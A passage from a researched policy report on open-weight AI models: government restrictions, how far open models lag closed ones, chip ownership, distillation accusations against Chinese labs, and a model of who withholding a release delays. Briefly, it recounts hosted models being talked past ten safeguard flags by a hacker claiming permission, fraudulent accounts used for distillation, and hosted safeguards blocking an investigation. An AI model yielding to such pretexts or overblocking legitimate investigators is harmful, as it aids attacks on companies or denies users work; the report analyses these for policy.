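The US government has discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models since at least 2025 but has not done so. That year the Commerce Department examined adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would in effect have stopped Americans from using their technology without a license, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). After Kimi K3 appeared, officials considered milder steps, such as limits on government purchases and security warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese companies that stole American technology through distillation. By mid-October it had neither imposed such sanctions nor added the companies to the Entity List, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

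In November, Trump administration officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The plan would cover companies like Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear how much support the idea had. Two House committee chairs were also investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI, although a US government website had used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. Disclosure might make American companies less dependent on China, but it would not stop criminals from downloading open-weight models.

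The US government has been stricter with American closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose which organizations got their most powerful models first. In July 2026, CNBC learned that the administration had begun choosing instead, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though a White House official denied that the administration approved releases. Forlini wrote that month that the government was also finalizing a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before release. The government's testing center, CAISI, assesses Chinese open-weight models, but it finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after Z.AI released it.

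The European Union has come closer to a general testing rule. Under the Code of Practice that accompanies its AI Act, developers of open models that pose systemic risks evaluate the models, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. Özcan and colleagues describe the code as voluntary guidance for complying with the Act.

China's commerce ministry began leading closed-door talks in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models at home, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers,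 so it should not affect the published weights of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. It also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that developers might need permission before uploading a new model on the list. That would give Beijing some control over how capable China's open-weight models can be.

### Whom each rule binds, and who decides

No government can apply its rules to every developer. In June 2026, the US government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 abroad just as Z.AI released GLM-5.2 with open weights. The South China Morning Post reported that Z.AI's shares rose by almost a third in a day.

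A danger threshold therefore protects people only if nearly every capable developer accepts one. OpenAI kept gpt-oss below its own limit, but Moonshot could still publish a model above it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons may be possible, because China would also suffer from them. Members of an unofficial US-China dialogue convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University have explored whether the two countries could coordinate against misuse by nonstate groups. A Chinese developer helped write the November framework, which is mildly encouraging, but the framework doesn't bind that developer's rivals.

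Enforcing a global threshold could take a great deal of effort. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though inspectors had uranium to track.

Whoever sets the threshold also gains power. A government could fail a rival's model on a pretext, or keep a capability from the public while its own military uses it. Buterin expects governments to exempt their militaries from AI safety rules, and he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI. If developers set their own thresholds, a committee inside a company decides what everyone else may download. Publishing the tests and having several countries repeat them would make abuse harder, but someone would still have to decide what to do when the results disagree.

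Delaying a model's release helps defenders only until another developer publishes an equally capable one. If one company holds back a model for six months and another releases its equivalent after two weeks, defenders get two weeks. But a delay gives whoever controls early access less lasting power than a permanent threshold would, because the selected partners lose their advantage once the weights are published. People who fear concentrated control might therefore accept a delay more readily, provided that nobody can keep postponing the release.

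Defensive technology depends least on international agreement. Brazil can clean the air in its hospitals and repair its software whatever Washington or Beijing decides. Buterin's emergency pause would be much harder to make work across borders. Any one of the three international bodies that would have to sign could stop most of the world's AI by refusing, and a country that made its own chips could leave the mechanism out.

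## How much power a downloaded model gives its holder

People who hope open weights will keep power balanced assume that holders of a capable model can do much of what the leading AI companies can. That depends on how good the model is, how many chips the holders have to run it on, and whether someone publishes a better model when the current one becomes outdated.

### How far open models trail closed ones

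Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it compared when closed and open-weight models had reached the same scores since the start of 2023. Open models were about three months behind on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. At times there was no gap, as in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

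In May 2026 Epoch AI made a new estimate of how far open models had lagged behind closed ones that year. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 index points, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This method favors open models, because Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as level if it scored higher in just 5% of the samples. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

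In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst and others for a security expert with more than ten years' experience. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks on their own. In one attack, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

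AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. CAISI, the US government's testing center, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

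Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) scored models on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index. GLM-5.3, the best open model at the time, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

The most recent figures are from December 3, 2026, when Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, 177 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model came out. Raschka's measure gives the gap on a single date, so it varies more than Epoch's averages.

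The measures also differ because open models are better at some things than others. In a September 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed closed ones by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so AISI's four to seven months and Epoch's later six to seven don't show that the gap in hacking is widening. GLM-5.3 also had a harder target to match, because two closed models released in April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded.

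All these figures probably understate how far open models lag in practice. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues gave Kimi K3 a higher composite score than Claude Fable 5 in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

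The figures also leave out models that companies have finished but not released. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, and calculate that 114 days then passed before the release of Fable. If a company's staff have a model four months before the public does, and the best open model trails the public ones by three months, outsiders with downloaded weights are seven months behind the staff. The seven-month gap is more relevant than the three-month one for anyone worried about a small group inside a company using its best AI to seize power.

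### What a lag means when progress is fast

A three-month lag matters more when models are improving quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) tracked progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, so a three-month lag amounts to nearly one doubling.

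If open models trail by *L* months and the horizon doubles every *D* months, the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as the best open model can. The table gives this ratio for two lags and three doubling times. METR estimated a doubling time of seven months in early 2025, and the two-month column is hypothetical.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 2 months |
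|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 8.0 |

In November 2026, the best closed model manages 27-hour tasks, and the length of task that models can handle is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, an open model three months behind would manage tasks of about 15 hours, and one six months behind about 8.5 hours. In September, Mozilla estimated from older METR data that open models trailed by 4.4 months and that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, which implies a doubling time of 5.5 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would mean that closed models could handle tasks 2.3 times as long.

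But the lag may shrink as progress speeds up. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning when a closed developer introduced a new kind of model. Open models matched the first closed model of each era in about half the time they had taken in the era before. They needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which began the current era of agents. If the lag halves whenever the doubling time halves, the ratio between the time horizons of closed and open models stays the same. Mozilla found that the time horizon of open models was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models.

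Epoch's general index is weaker evidence that open models are catching up. The average gap was 7 points in the October 2025 study and 8 in the May 2026 one, a difference well within the margin of error. Open models seem to have roughly kept pace with closed models since 2023, which is impressive given how much closed models' progress had sped up by the end of that period.

### If AI automates AI research

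A lag of a few months could become decisive if AI takes over AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check these conclusions properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

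Suppose a company starts three months ahead of open developers, and automating its research with AI then lets it progress twice as fast as they do for a year. In that year it makes the progress that would take them 24 months, so its lead grows from three months to 15. This toy calculation assumes that open developers learn nothing from the company's products and can't automate their own research, and neither assumption seems likely to hold. Anyone who can buy access to a strong closed model can use it to write code for an open one and train the open one on its answers.

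In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's findings convinced him that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought. They changed his view less on whether progress would then keep accelerating, which he considers far from inevitable. Better models supply more research labor, but researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and a shortage of it could slow them down later even though it has not done so yet. If he is right about that, the developers with the most chips would have the advantage, and downloading a model's weights does not provide any chips.

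### When a weaker model is good enough

Many people don't need the best model. The blog post *Open-weights AI models have become good enough* describes a programmer's trial in July 2026, in which Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Fable each built a web application from the same specification. The results were very similar, and another AI model reviewed the code and approved all three. This was a single informal test, but usage data also suggests that open-weight models are good enough for many people. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight.

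Mozilla also describes the gap between open and closed models in terms of how long tasks take a person. At the time of its estimate, both could do tasks of less than about eight hours and neither could reliably do tasks of more than about twelve, so closed models had an advantage only on the tasks in between. Someone translating a contract or checking a budget for errors gains little from a model that could also do something much harder.

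This argument holds for ordinary work, including some of the work that keeps power in check. A parliamentary committee that wants to read 40,000 pages of procurement records needs a model that reads well, even if the ministry has a better one. The argument is much weaker when two sides compete directly. If a company and its regulator are each looking for weaknesses in the other's legal case, or two armies are planning against each other, the side using a model that was excellent last year may lose to the side with a slightly better one today. Supporters of open weights usually have such contests in mind when they talk about resisting a tyrant. Open models are therefore probably more useful for working without a provider's permission than for winning a fight against the provider.

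### The chips needed to run Kimi K3

Even a model as good as the best closed one would be of limited use to someone who could run only one copy of it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed fairly heavily, to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need 18 chips. A more realistic setup is three servers with eight chips each, which leaves some memory for the text the model is working on. Solaiman and colleagues' figures imply a price of roughly $25,000 per chip, so the 24 chips would cost about $600,000. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be needed.

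The table compares what several holders could run at 24 chips per copy.

| Holder | Chips | Copies of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| A person with a top gaming graphics card | 1, with 32 gigabytes | none |
| Stanford University's Marlowe cluster | 248 H100s | 10 |
| The UK's public Isambard-AI supercomputer | 5,448 chips of a similar class | about 230 |
| OpenAI at the end of 2025 | equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s | about 70,000 |

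The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The number of copies is only a rough guide, because the figure measures the chips' speed rather than their memory, OpenAI uses many of the chips for training, and a single copy can answer many people at once. Still, OpenAI had about 300 times as much computing power as one of the most powerful public AI machines in Europe. When OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills in July 2026, it ran tens of thousands of agents. A university that downloaded an equally good model could run far fewer, and would have to take the computing power from its other research.

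### Who owns AI computing power

According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners, and their share had been falling. The distribution by location is similar. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving 18% for all other countries.

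Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the best closed models, mostly rent their chips from cloud companies. Together they probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta included, the total was probably under half. This is encouraging for people who want to run open models, because most of the world's chips are used elsewhere and some are available to rent.

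AI computing power may become more concentrated. Epoch considers a case in which two leading companies start with 20% of the world's supply. If they quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch calls this a naive illustration, since such growth would soon require enormous investment. But the two companies' demand already helped raise the price of renting a chip by about 30% in early 2026.

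In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that openness alone does not undo the concentration of power in AI. Publishing a model lets outsiders inspect it, reuse it and build on it. But a few large companies still control the other things an AI system needs, including data, labor, software frameworks and computing power, as well as most of the routes to paying customers. Widder and colleagues added that these companies can profit from openness. Many researchers build their models with PyTorch, free software that Meta created, so their work fits easily into Meta's own systems. Companies can also use the language of openness to argue against regulation.

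Ownership of chips has become more concentrated since they wrote, which supports their argument. But published weights have changed who profits from AI and who sets the rules for using it. Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models for paying customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day by August 2026. Cloutier and colleagues put that at twice the volume OpenAI was handling for developers in late March. Fireworks's customers no longer need OpenAI's permission, but part of their money still goes to whoever owns the chips. Open weights seem to take power away from the developers of closed models but do very little to reduce the power of the cloud companies.

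For years, developers improved models mainly by using more computing power to train them. Since late 2024 they have also improved results by letting a model use more computing power for each answer, for example to reason at greater length or try many solutions. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and 88% when it used 172 times as much computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if this trend continued, published or stolen weights would matter less, because only people with a lot of chips could get the best results from them.

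Ord's point weakens both the case for open weights and the case against them, because neither a town council nor a small group of terrorists can get the best performance out of a model that needs thousands of chips. But Ord also noted that a developer can use the extra computing power during training instead, by having a model work on hard problems for a long time and then training a new model to give the same answers quickly. Anyone who downloaded the new model would get much of the benefit without having to run the long reasoning.

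### Falling costs, small models and rented hardware

Hardware requirements for a given level of ability fall quickly. Mozilla found that the price of using the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 had dropped about sixtyfold in 45 months, halving roughly every eight months. In August 2025, Epoch reported that models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

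A citizen with a good home computer can therefore expect to have this year's leading abilities next year. But if the best closed model's time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold over that year. In September 2026, the best model that fit on one server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, and the best that fit on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

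Holders can also rent chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the 24 chips used to run Kimi K3 cost $48 an hour. A newspaper could run the model for an eight-hour day for less than $400, and a parliament could run it all year for about $420,000. Most people would pay less by buying answers from a company that hosts the model for many customers. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

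Anyone who runs a model on rented chips depends on the chips' owner, who can raise the price or turn them away. On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised its price for generated text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old one, the first such increase Mozilla had recorded for an open model. A DeepSeek customer can take the same weights to another host, which a customer of a closed model can't do. But many hosts rent their chips from the same few cloud companies, and a government could order those companies to cut off a foreign parliament.

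Running a model also takes skilled staff. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, projects using open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach real use than those using closed models. Mozilla attributes the gap to a lack of good tools rather than to the models' ability. When asked what made open models difficult, 27% of developers named hardware costs and 17% said performance wasn't good enough.

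### Dependence on a few companies

Few people who download a model could train its successor, so most depend on the companies that publish new ones. Lambert lists ten key open-weight releases between January 2025 and August 2026. Nine came from five Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI), and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss. All four releases he lists for 2026 came from Moonshot or Z.AI.

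Any of these companies could stop publishing, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Alibaba already keeps some models closed, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, which it offered only as hosted services, according to Epoch's data. Giving away weights brings a company attention and customers while it is behind, but if it took the lead, it would have much more to lose by letting competitors host its best model. Beijing could also withhold permission to publish, or investors could lose patience.

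Suppose open releases stopped while the best open model was three months behind, and closed models kept improving at METR's November 2026 rate. After a year the lag would be 15 months, and the best closed model could do tasks about 18 times as long as the best open model could. The downloaded copies would still do everything they did before, so a hospital using them might barely notice. But a legislature that was counting on them to keep up with a powerful company would lose most of its protection in that year.

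New companies can start supplying open-weight models, which makes a complete halt in supply less likely. Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, 2026. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* notes that Moonshot came close to OpenAI and Anthropic with far fewer resources, so a developer doesn't have to be among the richest to publish a strong model. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro briefly ranked second among all models on the Artificial Analysis index when Moonshot announced it.

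Governments could also pay for open models. A Swiss public consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code, though the model is far weaker than the best closed ones. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a medium-sized country could afford one. But to stay within three months of the best closed models, it would have to pay for a new one several times a year, or share the cost with other countries and agree with them on what to publish.

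## Whom withholding a model delays

Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable capability. An intelligence agency may have several alternatives, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have none. Keeping the weights private could then delay the volunteer longer than the agency, which is the opposite of what the developer wants.

### Routes to a substitute

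Stolen weights are the most complete substitute for a released model. But stealing them takes skilled hackers or a bribed employee, so theft mainly suits states and rich criminal groups. Distillation needs only a model's answers, but it usually produces a weaker model, and the distiller has to pay for training.

People whom a developer refuses to serve can also buy access from an intermediary. Lawfare describes how sellers in China get around the ban on Chinese users of American AI services. They make fake IDs to pass identity checks, and if that fails they may travel to low-income countries and recruit people to complete the checks in person. "Transfer stations" relay customers' questions to Anthropic and hide where they came from. The customers include professors, students and hobbyists as well as AI companies. They can easily lose this access, because the developer still runs the model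 and can close an account once it notices.

The easiest way to get the capabilities of a withheld model is to use a rival's release. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, gives the example of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in late January 2026. An independent evaluation found that on structured cybersecurity tasks it was competitive with two closed models released one to two months earlier, but that it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren concludes that governments cannot keep dangerous models from bad actors and should concentrate on securing computer systems.

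When a rival developer releases a model, defenders get it on the same day as attackers. Attackers gain an advantage mostly through illegal routes, such as stealing weights or opening fraudulent accounts, which few defenders, such as hospitals, would use.

### The accusation against Alibaba's Qwen lab

In a letter dated June 10, 2026, Anthropic told two leading members of the US Senate Banking Committee that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had illicitly distilled Claude. Anthropic said they used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). It called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company. In February it had accused three other Chinese developers of doing the same on a smaller scale: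 MiniMax with over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot with over 3.4 million and DeepSeek with over 150,000.

The figures for Alibaba average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer might reach. Some accounts were probably much more active than others, but the average suggests why a provider may struggle to tell distillation from ordinary use.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters and had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the paper covered the story. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He said distillation was common in the industry and that the allegations were meant to curb China's progress.

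China's Ministry of Commerce issued a firmer denial in response to a later American accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true if Chinese companies distill only their own models or one another's.

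Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company had disrupted since December 2025. By then Anthropic was accusing seven China-based labs, including Xiaomi, WDEZ reported. Other American companies describe similar attempts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, and Google documented attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models. Three separate reports make the practice more believable, but all three companies would benefit from action against Chinese competitors, and outsiders cannot check their account records. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much any Chinese model improved.

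Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that current US export controls do not cover unauthorized distillation at scale. A developer could prevent such distillation by not selling access to its model, but this would also shut out its paying customers, many of whom are defenders.

### Three groups and four policies

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of this problem. Supporters of release often ask developers to measure marginal risk, and Commey in effect asks them to measure it separately for each group of people. His model has three:

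- Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organized criminal groups, will look for a substitute if the developer withholds its model.
- Opportunistic attackers won't go to that trouble, but some will misuse a model that is easy to get.
- Defenders are the many independent organizations and software maintainers who could use the model to protect people.

The developer has already trained the model and chooses one of four policies. Under controlled access, it keeps the weights and decides who can use the model. With a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model early and everyone else gets the weights on a set date. The developer can also publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards (safeguarded release) or with very few (minimally restricted release). Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries will remove the default safeguards, but that the safeguards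 will still deter some opportunistic attackers.

He scores each policy by its benefits minus its harms, and gives later years less weight. At the baseline, a benefit or harm one year away counts for about 70% as much as one today. Each policy can also carry a one-time penalty for irreversible losses.

Under controlled access, adversaries and defenders wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes this time is exponentially distributed, so the chance of finding a substitute in the next month doesn't depend on how long the search has already lasted. Each group has its own substitution rate, and its average wait in years is one divided by that rate. The baseline rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Commey chose these rates to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data.

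A group with several independent routes succeeds as soon as any one of them works, so its overall rate of success is the sum of the rates for each route. If an intelligence agency has four routes that would each take four years on average, its average wait is one year. A small charity that can use only one of those routes waits four years on average.

### When adversaries gain from restriction

The first result is that, under restriction, adversaries get more access over time than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. At the baseline, an adversary has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, and a defender has a 50% chance. Immediate release would raise both chances of access to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

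This doesn't mean that the developer should publish the weights. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get the new capability, so release gives them nearly all of it. Release can also add more capability for adversaries than for defenders. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need eight months on average to find a substitute and adversaries need five years, so after one year release has added 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders. Even if adversaries find substitutes faster, release can add more for them when the model is much more useful for attack than for defense.

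### How fast adversaries must be for release to win

Commey's second result uses a simpler version of the model, in which harm is proportional to adversaries' capability. Controlled access then prevents a fraction *ρ*/(*λ* + *ρ*) of the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do with immediate access, where *λ* is their substitution rate and *ρ* is the discount rate (0.35 at the baseline). With *λ* at 0.95, controlled access prevents about 27%. If adversaries needed only four months on average to find a substitute, it would prevent about 10%.

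Release is the better policy if the net value of its other effects is greater than the harm that controlled access would prevent. Help for defenders and wider benefits add to that value, while opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses reduce it. Controlled access prevents less harm as adversaries get faster, so there can be a single threshold speed above which release is better. For example, if the net value is 27% of the harm, the threshold is close to Commey's baseline.

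But there may be no threshold at which the better choice changes. If opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses outweigh all the other benefits of release, controlled access is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes. Large enough benefits would make release better even if adversaries could never find a substitute.

So even if China or a criminal gang will soon have a comparable model, supporters of release still need to show that the people who gain access only through the release will do more good than harm.

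### The defender-first window

Selected defenders who get a model early still need time to turn it into protection, for instance by repairing the flaws it finds. A defender-first window gives them a real head start only if they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The probability of this is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*T*)),

where *μ* is the defenders' deployment rate, *λ* is the adversaries' substitution rate and *T* is the length of the window in years. The first part is the chance that defenders would beat the adversaries if the window never closed. The second part lowers that chance when the window is too short for either side to have finished.

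In the baseline case, *μ* is 2.5, so defenders take almost five months on average. The table gives the probability of a head start in this case and in two others, one with faster adversaries and one with faster defenders.

| Window | Baseline | Adversaries average four months | Defenders average two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 9% | 62% |
| Three months | 42% | 34% | 96% |
| Six months | 60% | 43% | 96% |
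| One year | 70% | 45% | 96% |
| No limit | 72% | 45% | 96% |

A two-week window, about what Z.AI allowed before it published GLM-5.3, does little unless defenders are very fast. Adversaries' speed hardly changes the effect of so short a window, because few of them find a substitute in two weeks, but it matters much more for long windows. If adversaries take four months on average to find a substitute, extending the window from six months to a year adds only about two percentage points.

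These probabilities are for one typical deployment and don't measure how much of society the selected defenders protect. A bank that repairs its own software in a week doesn't protect a water company that wasn't selected. The formula also leaves out faulty repairs and the possibility that a selected defender leaks the model. Commey recommends tying the release to milestones, such as tested repairs and the number of systems protected, because a date alone doesn't show that anyone is safer.

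### Which policy wins, and how often

In the full model, harm grows faster than the adversaries' advantage over defenders. Commey scored the four policies at his baseline, then compared them in 2,048 settings that combined different values of 13 inputs. Higher scores are better, but they have no natural unit.

| Policy | Baseline score | Settings won |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded release | −1.112 | 43.6% |
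| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted release | −1.955 | 6.8% |

A defender-first window of 1.72 years wins narrowly at the baseline. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed.

Safeguarded release is the best policy in 43.6% of the 2,048 settings, but this is not the probability that it is best in practice, because nobody knows whether the settings are equally likely or whether the real world resembles any of them. The percentages also depend on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of settings when he narrows every range and in 32.3% when he widens them, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4%.

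The results depend more on opportunistic misuse than on how quickly adversaries find a substitute. Controlled access comes out ahead in 2.5% of settings when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. Its share falls from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters for substitution. Someone deciding whether to publish a model should therefore probably spend more effort estimating how many new attackers it would create than how quickly foreign rivals could find a substitute.

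Commey's baseline assumes that controlled access leaves only 4% of the opportunistic misuse that minimally restricted release would allow. That figure may be too low for hacking. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies using two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, they flagged ten policy violations, and he got past each one by rewording his request. A single case can't establish how much misuse hosted models allow, but if it is typical, controlled access loses part of its main advantage.

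### How the model treats power

Commey's calculation includes the concentration of power in two places. The first is each policy's stream of benefits, which covers competition, privacy and local control. These benefits shrink if the policy makes people dependent on a provider or exposes them to its surveillance. The second is a one-time loss that controlled access can carry, for events such as a security breach at the provider or political capture, in which a government or faction takes control of it. A defender-first window carries part of this loss, and a longer window carries more of it.

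The baseline gives controlled access no penalty for capture and similar failures, but gives safeguarded release a penalty of 0.38 because nobody can recall the weights. Across the 2,048 settings, the penalty for controlled access ranges from zero to 0.65. Controlled access wins in 25.8% of settings in the lowest quarter of that range and 12.7% in the highest. Raising this penalty hurts controlled access about as much as making adversaries faster does.

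A reader who fears a lasting tyranny might put the cost far above 0.65, and controlled access would then be the better option even less often. But that reader would also have to raise the cost of an attack to account for irreversible losses, and Commey's model does not determine how the two compare. Its discount rate is so high that a year of harm a decade from now counts for only about 3% as much as a year of harm today. The analyst therefore has to represent both losses mainly through one-time costs of their own choosing.

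A faction that took over an AI company would probably have less power if others soon had comparable models, but the analysis also assumes that the harm from capture stays the same however quickly other people find substitutes.

Commey discusses the developer's incentives. A company that earns money from controlled access may restrict its model more than is good for society, even if the restriction protects nobody. A company that wants to undercut a competitor may release too much, because misuse harms other people.

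### What the model leaves out

Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. This rules out a single event that supplies both, such as Moonshot's release of Kimi K3. If most substitutes arrive this way, the two groups wait nearly the same time, and any advantage for adversaries must come from theft, fraud or better hardware. Hardware may matter a lot, because Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 chips, which a national intelligence agency probably has and a small hospital does not.

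The baseline may also overestimate how long both groups wait. AISI found that open-weight models matched closed ones at hacking after four to seven months, much less than the baseline's average waits of 13 and 17 months. Commey warns that such a lag doesn't measure how long a particular group takes to obtain a model and put it to use. Still, the lag makes the four-month adversary column in the table of windows look more realistic than the baseline.

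In the model, controlled access gives most defenders nothing at the start. This fits an AI model that its developer reserves for a few organizations, but it fits less well when anyone can pay for hosted access. A town council that subscribes to Claude doesn't need a substitute unless the provider's safeguards block its work, as hosted models' safeguards did when Hugging Face investigated the July attack.

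The model also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that adversaries don't learn from one another. It covers only one release at a time, so it leaves out any help that published weights give to the developers of the next model.

Nobody has measured the quantities that matter most. Commey lists six, including how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute, how long defenders need to turn access into working protection, and how many attackers would act only if a model were easy to get. Until these are measured, developers are guessing when they say that withholding a model gives defenders more time or that releasing it will mostly help defenders.

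### Whether restriction moves risk out of sight

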